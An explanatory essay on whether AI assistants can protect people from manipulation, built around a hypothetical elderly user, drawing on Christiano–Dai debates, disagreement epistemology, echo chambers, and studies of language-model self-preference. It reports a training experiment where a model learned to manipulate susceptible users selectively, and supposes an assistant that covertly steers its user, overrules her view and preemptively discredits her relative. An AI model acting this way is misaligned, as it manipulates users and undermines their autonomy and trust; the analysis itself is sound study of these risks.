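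Christiano thought such software was feasible because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a thousand letters urging Ruth to sell her house, predicts her reaction to each, and sends the one most likely to work for reasons she would reject if she understood them. An equally capable AI on Ruth's side can read that letter, make the same prediction and warn her. If the letter leads her to a false conclusion, her AI can explain the mistake. If it threatens her, her AI can help her keep to whatever policy on threats she prefers.

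He acknowledged that attackers have one large advantage, since a defender has to cover every weakness and an attacker needs to find only one. He thought arrangements like the deposits would partly make up for it.

The hard part is determining which reasons Ruth would reject if she understood them. Dai asked how an AI would calculate how far a message pulls someone away from ideal deliberation. Christiano replied with a simplified case that has three quantities. Let *X* be the judgment Ruth would reach by some ideal process of deliberation, *X′* the judgment she actually reaches while living among other people and reading her post, and *X″* her AI's best estimate of *X* once it has seen *X′*. The AI acts on *X″*, so an attacker who wants to change what it does must change *X″*. He tries to do so by sending Ruth a message *M* that distorts *X′*.

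Suppose we score Ruth's enthusiasm for moving from 0 to 100, and her AI predicts that a certain letter will raise her score by eight points whether or not moving is a good idea. She reads the letter, and her score rises from 45 to 53. The AI subtracts the eight points it predicted and leaves its estimate of *X* unchanged. If her score had risen by only two points, the AI would have lowered its estimate, because the letter had less effect than the AI predicted.

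The general result follows from a basic property of probability, which is that nobody can rationally expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. Write *A* for everything the attacker knows, and suppose Ruth's AI knows all of it too. Sending a message doesn't alter *X*, because *X* is what she would conclude under ideal conditions. If the attacker averages the AI's possible estimates over everything he is unsure of, he therefore gets back his own estimate of *X*:

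E[*X″* | *A*, *M*] = E[*X* | *A*]

*M* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker expects the same result from every message he could send. One of them may happen to work, but he cannot tell in advance which one.

Christiano added that a message which predictably changes *X′* also makes *X′* less informative about *X*. Ruth's AI cannot predict the letter's effect exactly, so after she reads it, her stated view is a noisier guide to what she would think on reflection, and the AI should rely on it less. An attacker who cannot steer the AI can therefore still make it give her view less weight. The AI also corrects only its own estimate. Ruth's view is still 53, and an AI that acts on 45 without telling her is overruling her.

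### Choosing the best of ten letters

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the defender knows. Suppose that honest letters about the move, sent without selection, shift Ruth's score by amounts that average zero and have a standard deviation of five points. An attacker drafts ten such letters, predicts the effect of each and sends the strongest. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the strongest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so he can expect to shift her score by about 7.7 points. Every letter may be true and politely worded, because he manipulates her by choosing which one to send. If the shifts added together, five letters chosen this way would move her score by nearly 40 points.

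A defender who knows that the sender picked the best of ten drafts can subtract 7.7 points. The letter alone is much weaker evidence of selection, since about one honest letter in sixteen is at least that strong by chance. A shift of 7.7 points is 5.6 times more likely from someone who picks the best of ten than from someone who sends a first draft. If one correspondent in twenty picks the best of ten, the letter raises the probability that this one did from 5% to about 23%. Three letters of that strength in a row would raise it to about 90%. Christiano expected defenders to catch on in roughly this way, by noticing after a few instances that the errors kept going in the same direction.

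But the calculation assumes that honest letters average out to zero. If moving is a good idea, an honest nephew's letters will keep pushing the same way because the reasons for moving stay the same. A defender who sees one message, or even a run of them, cannot tell from the strength of the push alone whether it comes from selection or from a good argument.

Christiano himself wrote that a capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion, but may not be able to tell whether the push is suspiciously strong or the conclusion is well supported. The defender hasn't seen the drafts the attacker threw away. Christiano thought this difficulty could arise only where the right answer depends on things that other people know and Ruth and her AI do not, or where her AI has reason to defer to a process that involves those people. This is normal in a family. The nephew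 knows what the flat is like and whether he wants his aunt's company or her money, and Ruth's AI has to learn both from people with an interest in the answer.

### Mistakes that nobody can detect

Dai had in mind a subtler attack than a letter about a house. The attacker tells his AI to talk to the target in his name, for a very long time if need be, until the target adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and starts to spread it. He also tells it to avoid anything that the target's software would flag. The result would read like a normal conversation about how to live. It might well contain a false philosophical claim, but neither the target nor the target's AI could find the error unless somebody had worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth.

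Dai has kept raising this objection. In response to *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023), Dai asked whether the proposal would work on philosophical topics, where people have no list of statements they can be very sure are true or false. Ruth's AI can check a burglary statistic, but it has nothing comparable to check when a friend from the prayer group argues that she owes the building fund a tenth of her pension.

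This objection weakens the argument from equal skill because predicting that an argument will persuade Ruth is a different task from knowing whether it should. Her AI may predict this as well as the attacker's AI does but be bad at judging whether the argument should persuade her, and the attack can work even if both AIs are bad at judging that. The equation above still holds for an AI whose estimates of *X* are sound. But Dai worries that on moral questions the AI may find a bad argument as convincing as Ruth does, in which case its estimate will change with hers.

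His other objection concerns how the protective software might filter what people say. He supposed that Christiano's AI would model what Dai would naturally say if nobody had compromised him, and treat anything unlikely under that model as a possible sign of an attack. The model would also have to predict how he might naturally change his mind. If Dai reached an unexpected view by his own thinking and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would raise his chance of being blocked. Dai concluded that moral progress would then depend more on what the filters expect and let through than on what human brains work out. A bad set of filters could also become permanent, because nobody could be sure whether a person seeking other people's help to improve them was actually an attacker trying to disable them.

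A filter like this would count against Ruth if she changed in a way her past didn't suggest. Suppose she comes home from a retreat and says she has been selfish with money all her life. An assistant that knew her as a careful saver would give that a low probability and look for someone who had unduly influenced her. In *Katz*, the California appeal judges refused to decide whether a conversion came from faith or coercive persuasion, but an assistant using the filter would decide it by how surprising the conversion was.

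In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai explains why he doubts that even a good model of a person would predict such changes. He compares human philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer without limit. The machine may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the present answer is the last. Dai divides the reasoning into parts. People propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and change inwardly as they do so, which affects how they later propose and evaluate. Machine learning might capture the evaluating, but it has few examples of the proposing to learn from, and the inward changes leave no direct record. Unless someone understands how the original machine works, there is no good way to know whether a copy will reach the same answers.

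One commenter on the essay suggested building better models until they agreed with each other and with people reasoning in protected conditions. Dai replied that the models could all fail on a class of philosophical problems and nobody would notice, because nobody would yet know those problems existed.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano said he would have the software look directly at a message's effects and the specific reason they were bad, instead of using a filter of that kind to work out whether someone had compromised the speaker. But he agreed that for the philosophical attack, his proposal would end up looking much like Dai's.

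He also proposed postponing the problem, since people do not have to settle their deepest moral questions during a period of rapid technological change. In the meantime, they can tell their AIs to keep them safe and not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. His main worry was that people would not wait, but would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to interfere. Postponement may suit a civilization, but it does not help Ruth much, because she is 78 and her prayer group wants an answer about the building fund.

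Christiano acknowledged that his simplified case leaves out several difficulties. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that *X* depends on. Deferring to Ruth is quite different from treating her opinion as evidence about *X*. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about *X*, and an attacker may know things about those people that Ruth's AI does not. He thought the problem, like computer security, might be too hard for civilization to cope with, even though it did not look especially hard in principle.

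In a related essay on separating deliberation from competition, Christiano wrote that he was not sure the problem of persuasion has a clean solution. People need to talk to one another to learn and to settle their differences, but those conversations also give them chances to mislead each other. In the comments, Dai guessed that humanity would lose well over half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed about 10% from failures that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and a further 10% from harder ones. Neither had data to support these guesses, but even the lower ones describe a very large loss.

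### The assistant sends messages too

Both men mostly pictured the attacker as an outsider and the AI as the defender. Dai also mentioned the danger that people might come under the undue influence of AI advisers that are extremely convincing but bad at philosophy. Ruth's assistant could fit that description without being malicious. It writes to her far more often than her nephew does, and like the attacker with his ten letters, it chooses what to send.

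A language model chooses some of what it says as it composes a reply, picking each word from many possible continuations. Much more of the choosing happened earlier, when training on people's ratings made some kinds of reply rare, and no one has to plan the result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concentrates on manipulation by AI that no human intended, because these systems keep showing abilities their designers did not foresee.

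*Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on simulated users, some of whom it could win over by manipulation. These users had slightly different character traits from the rest, and the model learned to recognise them by those traits and manipulate them selectively. Every countermeasure the researchers tried failed, and many made matters worse, although they had expected simple ones to prevent most of the manipulation. The most promising countermeasure used another language model as a judge to keep problematic behaviour out of the training data.

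The experiment used simulated users in a set-up designed to elicit this behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often commercial assistants behave this way. It does show that training can select which replies a user sees. In the example of the ten letters, a defender could correct for the attacker's selection only if it knew about that selection. Ruth never sees the replies that training made rare, and the assistant has no record of them in its conversations with her. Its developer is better placed to discover what training changed, though even a developer may not know which habits a round of training has strengthened.

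### Why the assistant cannot see its own effect

To conclude that someone has moved Ruth away from her own view, the assistant needs a *baseline*, which is its idea of what her own view was. It formed that baseline over two years of conversation, and it was influencing her the whole time.

More invented numbers illustrate the problem. Before Ruth had the assistant, her score for moving was 60. Two years of advice to keep the house, along with many stories about property fraud, lowered it to 40, and the assistant came to know her well only at that score. Her nephew then visited every Sunday for a couple of months, and her score rose back to 60. Measured from the assistant's baseline of 40, the nephew appears to have shifted her by 20 points and the assistant not at all, when the nephew actually reversed a 20-point shift the assistant had caused.

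The same holds for any numbers. Let *u* be Ruth's view without either influence, *a* the assistant's effect on it and *n* the nephew's. The baseline is *u* + *a*. The assistant measures the nephew's effect as (*u* + *a* + *n*) − (*u* + *a*), which correctly gives *n*. It measures its own as (*u* + *a*) − (*u* + *a*), which is zero however large *a* is. A more accurate model of Ruth would not help, because the model already accurately describes who she is after two years with the assistant. The error also grows with the assistant's influence, so the further the assistant has moved Ruth, the more suspicious anyone who moves her back will look.

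Christiano's argument doesn't help here. It works because the AI discounts a hostile message when it reads Ruth's opinion. The assistant would have to discount its own advice in the same way, which would require knowing *a*. But it has hardly any observations of Ruth from before it began to affect her. The transcripts of their first week come closest, if the developer has kept them.

One response is to hold the assistant to a stricter standard than the nephew. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. That seems right for an adviser with this much access to one person. But the assistant could satisfy even a strict limit on how far it may move Ruth if it measured from its own baseline, because the distance would always be zero.

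### Her past views

The assistant could compare Ruth's current views with those she held before she started using it. Her earlier views are the best baseline for measuring the assistant's effect on her, because they are free of its influence and other people can check them. For example, she may have written to a friend three years ago about whether she would ever move.

The letter is a poor standard for what she should think now. Since she wrote it, she has had a fall and her heating bills have gone up. An assistant that treated every departure from the letter as tampering would also guard her against changes of mind that came from her own experience. Dai worries about this case, in which people ask their AIs to guard them against value drift when nobody can reliably tell drift from progress. Other people, perhaps including the prayer group, influenced her old views too. And someone who has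 used an assistant since childhood will have no adult views from before then to use as a standard.

### Her views on reflection

Christiano's *X* is what Ruth would think on reflection. It has the great merit of letting her learn, but the assistant has no direct access to it. If the assistant simulates her thinking the matter over, the simulation starts from a model of her that already includes *a*. If it asks her to think the matter over herself, she will quite likely do so in conversation with the assistant.

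Asking her afterwards whether she is happy with the outcome is even less reliable, because an influence can make a person approve of it. In one example from discussions of AI alignment, an AI injects a person with heroin because it predicts that she will then want more.

It is safer to ask people in advance. Under one proposal from those discussions, people decide beforehand which influences they want, much like making a whitelist. Ruth might decide now that she wants her nephew's advice about the house and nobody's advice about religion, including the assistant's. People also proceed in short steps. Ruth judges this year whether her arrangements for next year look sound, and next year she judges those for the year after, so she doesn't have to trust a distant future self whom others may have shaped. The proposal's admitted weakness is that people's views develop in company, where others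 compete to influence them, and it can be hard to separate the company they want from manipulation that AI advisers make possible.

### Her views after hearing all sides

This baseline doesn't require guessing about an ideal Ruth. Her nephew, the assistant, and a friend who thinks she should stay put each make their case, and then she decides. It also reduces the effect of selection, since each side can send its best letter. In the earlier example, if two opponents each send the best of ten drafts, the expected shifts cancel out.

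The gains from picking the best draft stop cancelling out when one side can write more drafts. The best of a hundred letters is worth about 12.5 points, so a side that writes a hundred beats a side that writes ten by nearly five points, even if its case is no better. The nephew will probably write one, and even the expert debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could not keep up with an AI's output. If the assistant offers to present the nephew's case for him, it will choose his draft as well as its own.

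Dai made a similar point in another discussion, objecting to the suggestion that an AI could protect people from a one-sided argument by supplying the other side. Bad counterarguments can persuade people too, and friends might become afraid to send someone an idea if her AI could talk her into the opposite. Hearing all sides is therefore only as fair as whoever or whatever picks the speakers and decides how long each gets. The assistant is a poor choice for that job for the same reasons that it is a doubtful judge of the nephew.

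### Using more than one

These baselines go wrong for different reasons, so they can be used to check one another. Suppose Ruth's old letter favoured moving, she still favours it after a fortnight at her friend's without the assistant, and she favours it again after hearing from people who disagree. If the assistant still concludes that her nephew manipulated her into wanting to move, the most likely explanation is that the assistant's own baseline is wrong. If the results conflict, the assistant has little basis for judging his influence as a whole, and even less for discounting what he says because he disagrees with it.

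Without a baseline, the AI can still tell her that the burglary figures he quoted are wrong, that he has threatened to stop driving her to the hospital, or that a friend of his hopes to buy the house. It can also tell her that it has itself been advising her against the move for two years.

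## When is it fair to discount someone who disagrees with you?

Suppose Ruth's nephew visits for several Sundays, and she then tells the assistant she has decided to sell the house. The assistant had advised against selling, and it may treat her change of mind as a sign that he has manipulated her. Manipulation would explain what happened, but so would a good argument. Philosophers have studied the more general problem of how much weight to give someone who has considered the same question and reached a different answer.

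### The independence principle

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), uses the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends agree to add a 20% tip, split the total and round up to the nearest dollar. Each works out her share in her head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have equally good records at this, and neither is tired or drunk. The first friend might reason that the share is $43, so anyone who says $45 is wrong and she can ignore them. That would be a bad argument because it assumes the answer in dispute, and she could use it just as easily to dismiss a roomful of accountants who all got $45.

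Christensen's *independence principle* rules the argument out. When you decide how far to change your view because someone disagrees with you, you should judge her reliability without relying on the reasoning that led you to that view. You may still use other things you know about her, such as her record or how much wine she has drunk.

Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns a similar idea into a rule about probabilities. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, given what you now know about the circumstances. Suppose you know that your friend thinks badly in hot weather, and you would have expected her to be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements. If you disagree on a hot day, you can be 80% confident that she is wrong. But the circumstances cannot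 include the details of your own argument, because judging those would mean thinking through the disputed question again.

Elga defends the rule by asking what would happen without it. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. At first you think she is as good a judge as you are. If you were allowed to be 70% confident, each time you disagreed, that the mistake was hers, then after twenty disagreements about separate races you would be about 95% sure that you had been right more often than she had. You would have concluded that you were the better judge without knowing who won any of the races. An assistant could form a low opinion of Ruth's relatives in the same way, by counting every disagreement as probably their mistake.

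### When Ruth changes her mind

The assistant may have grounds for suspecting the nephew, such as false burglary figures, that it can check without first deciding whether Ruth should move. But if she has turned away from the assistant's advice, that looks suspicious only if the advice was good.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the nephew is manipulative, and that a manipulative nephew would have an 80% chance of changing Ruth's mind. The assistant also needs an estimate of how likely an honest nephew would be to change it. Call that *h*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is manipulative, given that she has changed her mind, is

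(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × *h*)

If the assistant assumes that an honest nephew would succeed only 10% of the time, its suspicion rises from 10% to 47%. If it assumes he would succeed 50% of the time, because its own advice may have been wrong, its suspicion rises only to 15%, even though Ruth and her nephew have behaved identically in both cases.

*h* depends on how confident the assistant is in its advice. Suppose an honest nephew would persuade Ruth 10% of the time if the advice was right and 90% of the time if it was wrong. An assistant that is certain it was right will set *h* at 10%, and one that thinks it was equally likely to be right or wrong will set it at 50%. If the assistant thinks there is a 25% chance it was wrong, *h* is 30% and its suspicion is 23%, which is already below the 25% at which the impartial judge described earlier would warn Ruth.

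If a stake makes the assistant too sure of its own advice, it will therefore be more suspicious of the nephew, whatever threshold it uses for warning Ruth. The calculation also favors the assistant by assuming it can tell who influenced Ruth and by how much, which the baseline problem makes doubtful.

The assistant might try to check how likely it is to be wrong by reconsidering the question of the house. That could catch a careless slip, but not a fault that affects every attempt. In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) gives the example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. Her altitude makes it likely that she is short of oxygen, which impairs judgment while leaving people feeling clear-headed. However often she repeats the calculation, she has the same reason to distrust it, and Christensen thinks she should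 lose confidence in the answer even if it is correct.

An assistant that tends to favour its own advice would be in a similar position. Rereading its case against the move would probably convince it again. It would do better to look for outside evidence, such as how often advice of this kind has turned out badly, or what an adviser who has not seen its answer thinks.

People find this sort of self-doubt difficult. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported surveys in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In another study, students compared themselves with other students on several qualities. The researchers then described the common tendency to rate oneself as better than average, and asked the students who had shown it how accurate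 their ratings were. About 63% said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only 24% accepted that they had rated themselves too highly.

People also tend to attribute disagreement to other people's bias, as Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin found in a series of studies, *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008). When the researchers led participants to see an opponent as biased, the participants responded more aggressively, and people who responded aggressively then looked biased to others. Similarly, if the assistant persuades Ruth that her nephew is biased and she becomes curt with him, he may lose his temper, and his anger will look like pressure.

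### Strangers, experts and the wrong address

Several philosophers think the independence principle asks too much. Christensen retells an objection from Jennifer Lackey that changes the restaurant story. You work out your share with pencil and paper, check it, and confirm it several times on a calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she says $45. Most people think you should keep your answer and suspect that something odd has happened to your friend. Yet your only reason for suspecting her seems to be your own calculation, which the principle tells you to set aside.

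Christensen replies that you have another reason to discount her answer. Two sober, sincere people who had both checked so thoroughly would almost never disagree. If you do disagree, one of you is probably joking, lying, unwell or only pretending to check, and you can rule out most of these possibilities for yourself but not for her. This reasoning relies on the fact that you checked carefully and doesn't assume that your answer is right, so you could have worked it out before the bill arrived. With mental arithmetic, however, the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which you cannot rule out for yourself.

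Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, takes a middle position. In a passage that Brian Besong quotes, she says the weight of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence you had in your belief and on any relevant "personal information", such as knowing that you are not joking. On this view, the assistant could stand firm on a burglary statistic that it has checked against police figures. It would have much less justification for standing firm on whether Ruth should move, because that depends on her health, her loneliness and what living near her nephew would be like.

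*From Independence to Conciliationism* (Lord 2013) offers a simpler counterexample. You have moved into a flat where someone called Adams used to live. A woman who sorts the post believes that Adams still lives there, because letters for Adams keep arriving. You know that only you and your roommate live there. Lord says you can surely dismiss her belief by pointing to what you have seen. But under the principle, you can say that you have more evidence than she does, but you can't use that evidence against her.

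In a later paper, Christensen answers that people confuse deciding whether a dissenter's opinion should worry them with explaining where she went wrong. You can stop worrying about the post sorter's opinion because she has never been inside the flat. After that, you can use everything you saw there to explain her mistake.

He tests the answer with a case in which both people have the same evidence. Two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data and disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. One of them has read the data correctly. She still cannot dismiss her colleague by saying that the data support rain, although Lord would allow that sort of argument about the flat. This suggests that the post sorter's lack of evidence explains why discounting their view seemed fair.

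In Lord's harder case, your roommate has seen everything you have and still thinks Adams lives with you. Lord holds that the evidence is enough to dismiss him, even if you learn he is sober and sane. Christensen could say that such a strange belief shows something has gone wrong with him. Both would let you ignore the roommate, and they disagree mainly about why. Neither explanation helps the assistant much with the nephew, because he has seen the flat he wants Ruth to move to and the assistant has not.

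Thomas Kelly also rejects the principle in *Online Papers*, an annotated list of his own work. Christensen describes Kelly as arguing that the ordinary duty to consider all your evidence is enough. An expert's disagreement is itself evidence, and once you add it to the rest, your belief may no longer be reasonable.

Christensen replies with an arithmetic example. You work out that 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15, and then learn that you had taken a drug that makes people get such sums wrong four times out of five without noticing. Your confidence in 15 should fall to about 20%. But your calculation proves that the answer is 15, and it would still prove this if you added the fact about the drug to your evidence. Learning about the drug can lower your confidence only if you stop relying fully on your own proof, as the independence principle requires.

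Explaining someone's mistake in detail does not exempt you from the principle either. Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving argued in 2013 that you can rely on your own reasoning when it shows exactly how a friend went wrong, for instance by falling for a decoy answer in a multiple-choice test. Christensen changes the test so that half the apparent decoys are really correct answers. You can still describe how your friend was fooled, but you have been wrong as often as she has, so the description gives you no reason to trust your answer over hers. Similarly, an assistant could tell Ruth that her nephew rings when she is tired and plays on her fear of falling, but he could reply in as much detail that the assistant has spent two years feeding her stories about fraud.

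### Cranks and swindlers

Critics also worry that the principle protects people whom nobody should take seriously. Most swindlers, however, are easy to discount. Suppose a caller tells Ruth that he works in her bank's fraud department and that she must move her savings to a "safe account" at once. The assistant can distrust him without relying on any disputed opinion of its own, because thieves often use this story and the bank does not ask customers to do this.

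The harder case is someone who disputes nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says most people are deluded and that Elvis has told him only people in foil hats can think straight. If you have to set aside everything he disputes, including your own sanity, you have almost nothing left to judge him by.

One possible rule for applying the principle requires you to change your view unless you have independent grounds for thinking yourself more reliable. Under that rule, you would have to change your view when the man in the foil hat disagrees with you. Christensen prefers a rule that requires you to change your view only to the extent that you have independent grounds for thinking the other person about as reliable as you. You could then keep your view, because the man in the hat has given you no such grounds.

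Repeated disagreement can also count against someone under certain conditions. Christensen supposes that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the remaining 1% are right only 1% of the time. You have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one fact, you should become much less sure of that fact. If the two conflict on seventeen facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly worthless, probably the stranger's.

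This does not contradict Elga's example of the races, because in the almanac case you had special grounds for trusting your own before the disagreements began. An assistant might have comparable grounds if outsiders had tested its advice. The disputed facts also have to be largely unrelated, so seventeen letters from the nephew about the house are closer to one disagreement than to seventeen.

Values are harder to test. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Elga thinks that if Ann sets aside her views on these matters, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is on moral questions, so his rule does not require her to give way. Christensen is less sure, since Ann still knows that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. Elga accepts that in practice his rule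 means deferring most to people who already share much of your outlook, but he thinks it still requires more deference than most people show.

Ruth's assistant and her prayer group may disagree as deeply as Ann and Beth. On Elga's view, the assistant could go on thinking that Ruth should not give a tenth of her pension to the building fund. But it could not accuse the group of manipulating her just because they disagree, since people can be wrong about what God wants and still put their case to her openly.

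Philosophers have not agreed on an exact version of the principle, and Christensen does not know precisely how much of a person's reasoning it should exclude. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples and proposes a version meant to avoid them. *More hope for conciliationism* treats it as an open question whether evidence that your thinking about something may be flawed should change your beliefs about it. If it should, the paper argues, you probably have to move towards the views of people who disagree with you and seem equally reliable.

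### Echo chambers

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) describes what can happen when a group discounts outsiders because they disagree. It distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which people often confuse. Members of an *epistemic bubble* do not hear from outsiders, perhaps by accident. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear from outsiders all the time but have learned to distrust them. The group builds up trust in its own members and discredits everyone else, and members must accept beliefs that support this difference in trust.

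If the assistant moves the nephew's letters to the bottom of the pile, Ruth is in something like a bubble, which she can escape by reading the letters. If it shows her every letter but has convinced her that he writes only to manipulate her, she is in something closer to an echo chamber, and reading more letters may make her trust him less. Nguyen was writing about communities, but the mechanism requires only a trusted source and a reason to distrust the others, so it can also work between one person and an assistant.

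The earlier calculation shows how suspicion can reinforce itself. Suppose the nephew later persuades Ruth to do something else, unrelated to the first matter, that the assistant also advised against. If the assistant still assumes that honest persuasion succeeds only 10% of the time, its suspicion rises from 47% to 88%. If it assumes 50%, its suspicion rises from 15% to 22%. Under the first assumption, almost anything the nephew persuades Ruth of becomes evidence against him.

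Nguyen thinks a person can be in an echo chamber without being lazy or irrational. Everyone has to rely on others to know whom to trust, so someone who starts with the wrong sources can reason carefully and still end up distrusting the right ones. His remedy is a kind of restart, in which a person suspends her beliefs about who is trustworthy and listens to everyone afresh. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student befriended him and invited him to Shabbat dinners. Ruth might try a restart by spending two weeks at her nephew's without the assistant commenting on what he says.

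### When a forewarning is fair

An adviser can discredit a critic before the critic speaks. Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption* in his 2021 paper of that name. A speaker makes a claim and warns the listener that she will meet evidence against it, suggesting that this evidence will be misleading. When she does meet it, she has been expecting it and sees no need to change her mind.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is turning her against her family. She thinks her nephew is 80% likely to complain about the assistant if this is true, and 20% likely if it is not. If he complains, her suspicion should rise to 31%. Now suppose the assistant has already told her that he will complain whether or not it is true, and she believes it. She now thinks the complaint is 80% likely either way, so when it comes, her suspicion stays at 10%. She may even trust the assistant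 more, because its prediction came true.

Begby thinks this technique can prepare someone for exploitation, and he calls this preparation epistemic grooming. But he does not condemn every use of the technique. People have limited time and knowledge, and a good teacher may warn students about a misleading argument they are likely to meet.

The caller from the "fraud department" is a clear case for warning Ruth in advance. The assistant can tell her that someone may ring with this story, that her bank does not ask customers to move money to a safe account, and that she can check by calling the number on the back of her card. Because the warning is about a particular lie, the reasons for believing the warning do not depend on whether the assistant is a good adviser, and Ruth can test it without asking the assistant anything more.

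Suppose instead that the assistant tells Ruth her nephew will accuse it of coming between them, and that controlling people always say this about anyone who helps their victims. An adviser who really was coming between them would have every reason to give the same warning, so the warning doesn't help Ruth tell a good adviser from a bad one. It also gives her a reason to dismiss her nephew's accusation, which is one of the few signs that could help. The assistant might believe everything it told her, and then the law on fraudulent calumny would not apply.

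Many real warnings fall between these two. If the nephew had been convicted of fraud, the assistant could fairly tell Ruth and add that he may play it down. She could look at the court record and hear his account. The warning would become unfair if the assistant added that she should therefore ignore anything he says about the assistant. His conviction is a reason to check his claims, but some of them may be true.

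Swindlers also forewarn their victims. The caller may tell Ruth that staff at her branch are part of the fraud and will try to stop her moving the money. An honest assistant has good reason to warn her that he will say this, so she may hear two sources each telling her to distrust the other. Hearing more from either will not settle which one to trust. She needs to ask someone who does not depend on either for information, such as the police or a solicitor she finds herself.

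## Do language models favour themselves when they judge?

If Ruth's assistant discounts her nephew only because he disagrees with it, it makes a mistake that any adviser could make. A language model may also be inclined to favour itself, its developer or other AIs. Researchers look for this bias by having models rate job candidates, code, story ideas and product descriptions. Their results can seem contradictory, partly because "self-preference" covers several different things. A model might favour whatever carries its own name, or judge something it has just done too leniently. It might also prefer text written in the style of language models, whichever model wrote it.

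### Telling a model who it is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports some of the largest effects, from 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. Many of the experiments used a word-pairing task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of very positive words (love, peace) and very negative ones (hate, war). It must write one of the names after each word. GPT favours itself if it puts its own name after the positive words and Gemini's after the negative ones. A model with no preference would make these pairings about half the time.

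On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the pairing that favoured themselves between 87% and 98% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the connection that programmers use. The likely reason is the website's system prompt, the company's instructions placed before the conversation, which apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Without that line, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

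This let the researchers change a model's identity. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of pairings with one added line identifying it as ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, but became roughly neutral instead of switching sides when told it was ChatGPT. Models also favoured the company behind their assigned name, even when the researchers had invented both the model and the company. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also favoured themselves under their real names, and a false name weakened or reversed the preference.

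Two tests by Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models were not just playing a part, though they don't completely rule this out. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT", which mentions the name without assigning it, did not produce the same preference for GPT. Telling models to be neutral and unbiased also changed little. The distinction hardly matters for Ruth, because if the company behind her assistant tells it its name at the start of every conversation, she gets the effect either way.

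Pairing words is very different from giving advice, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to help with realistic decisions. The models rated a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a hospital chatbot. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity the researchers had assigned them. A rating of the matching option was higher than a rating of the other option 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers repeated half of the experiments with an instruction to be neutral, this fell only to 64.9%.

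The differences in score were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the models favoured the matching option in 20 of 24 tests. They did so in all 12 tests under false identities and in 8 of 12 under their real names. Those eight were all six of GPT-4o's tests and two of Gemini's six. In one of the other four, Gemini rated a hospital chatbot built on Claude as safer than one built on Gemini. The 8 of 12 result is the better guide to a working assistant, which normally has its real name. Even so, in all 12 pairs of tests, a model's ratings were at least slightly more favourable to its own side when it was given its real name than when it was given the rival's.

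### Labels on the same work

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat on 2026 models. The study covered ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the results, the researchers had the models choose instead of write. Each model picked 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a pool of 200 single-sentence descriptions, and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

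In the first experiment, the judges did not know which model had made a selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the others, but this was mostly because good selections scored well across judges. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the rest, and nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The judges' remaining preference for their own selections was effectively zero, at 0.003 points.

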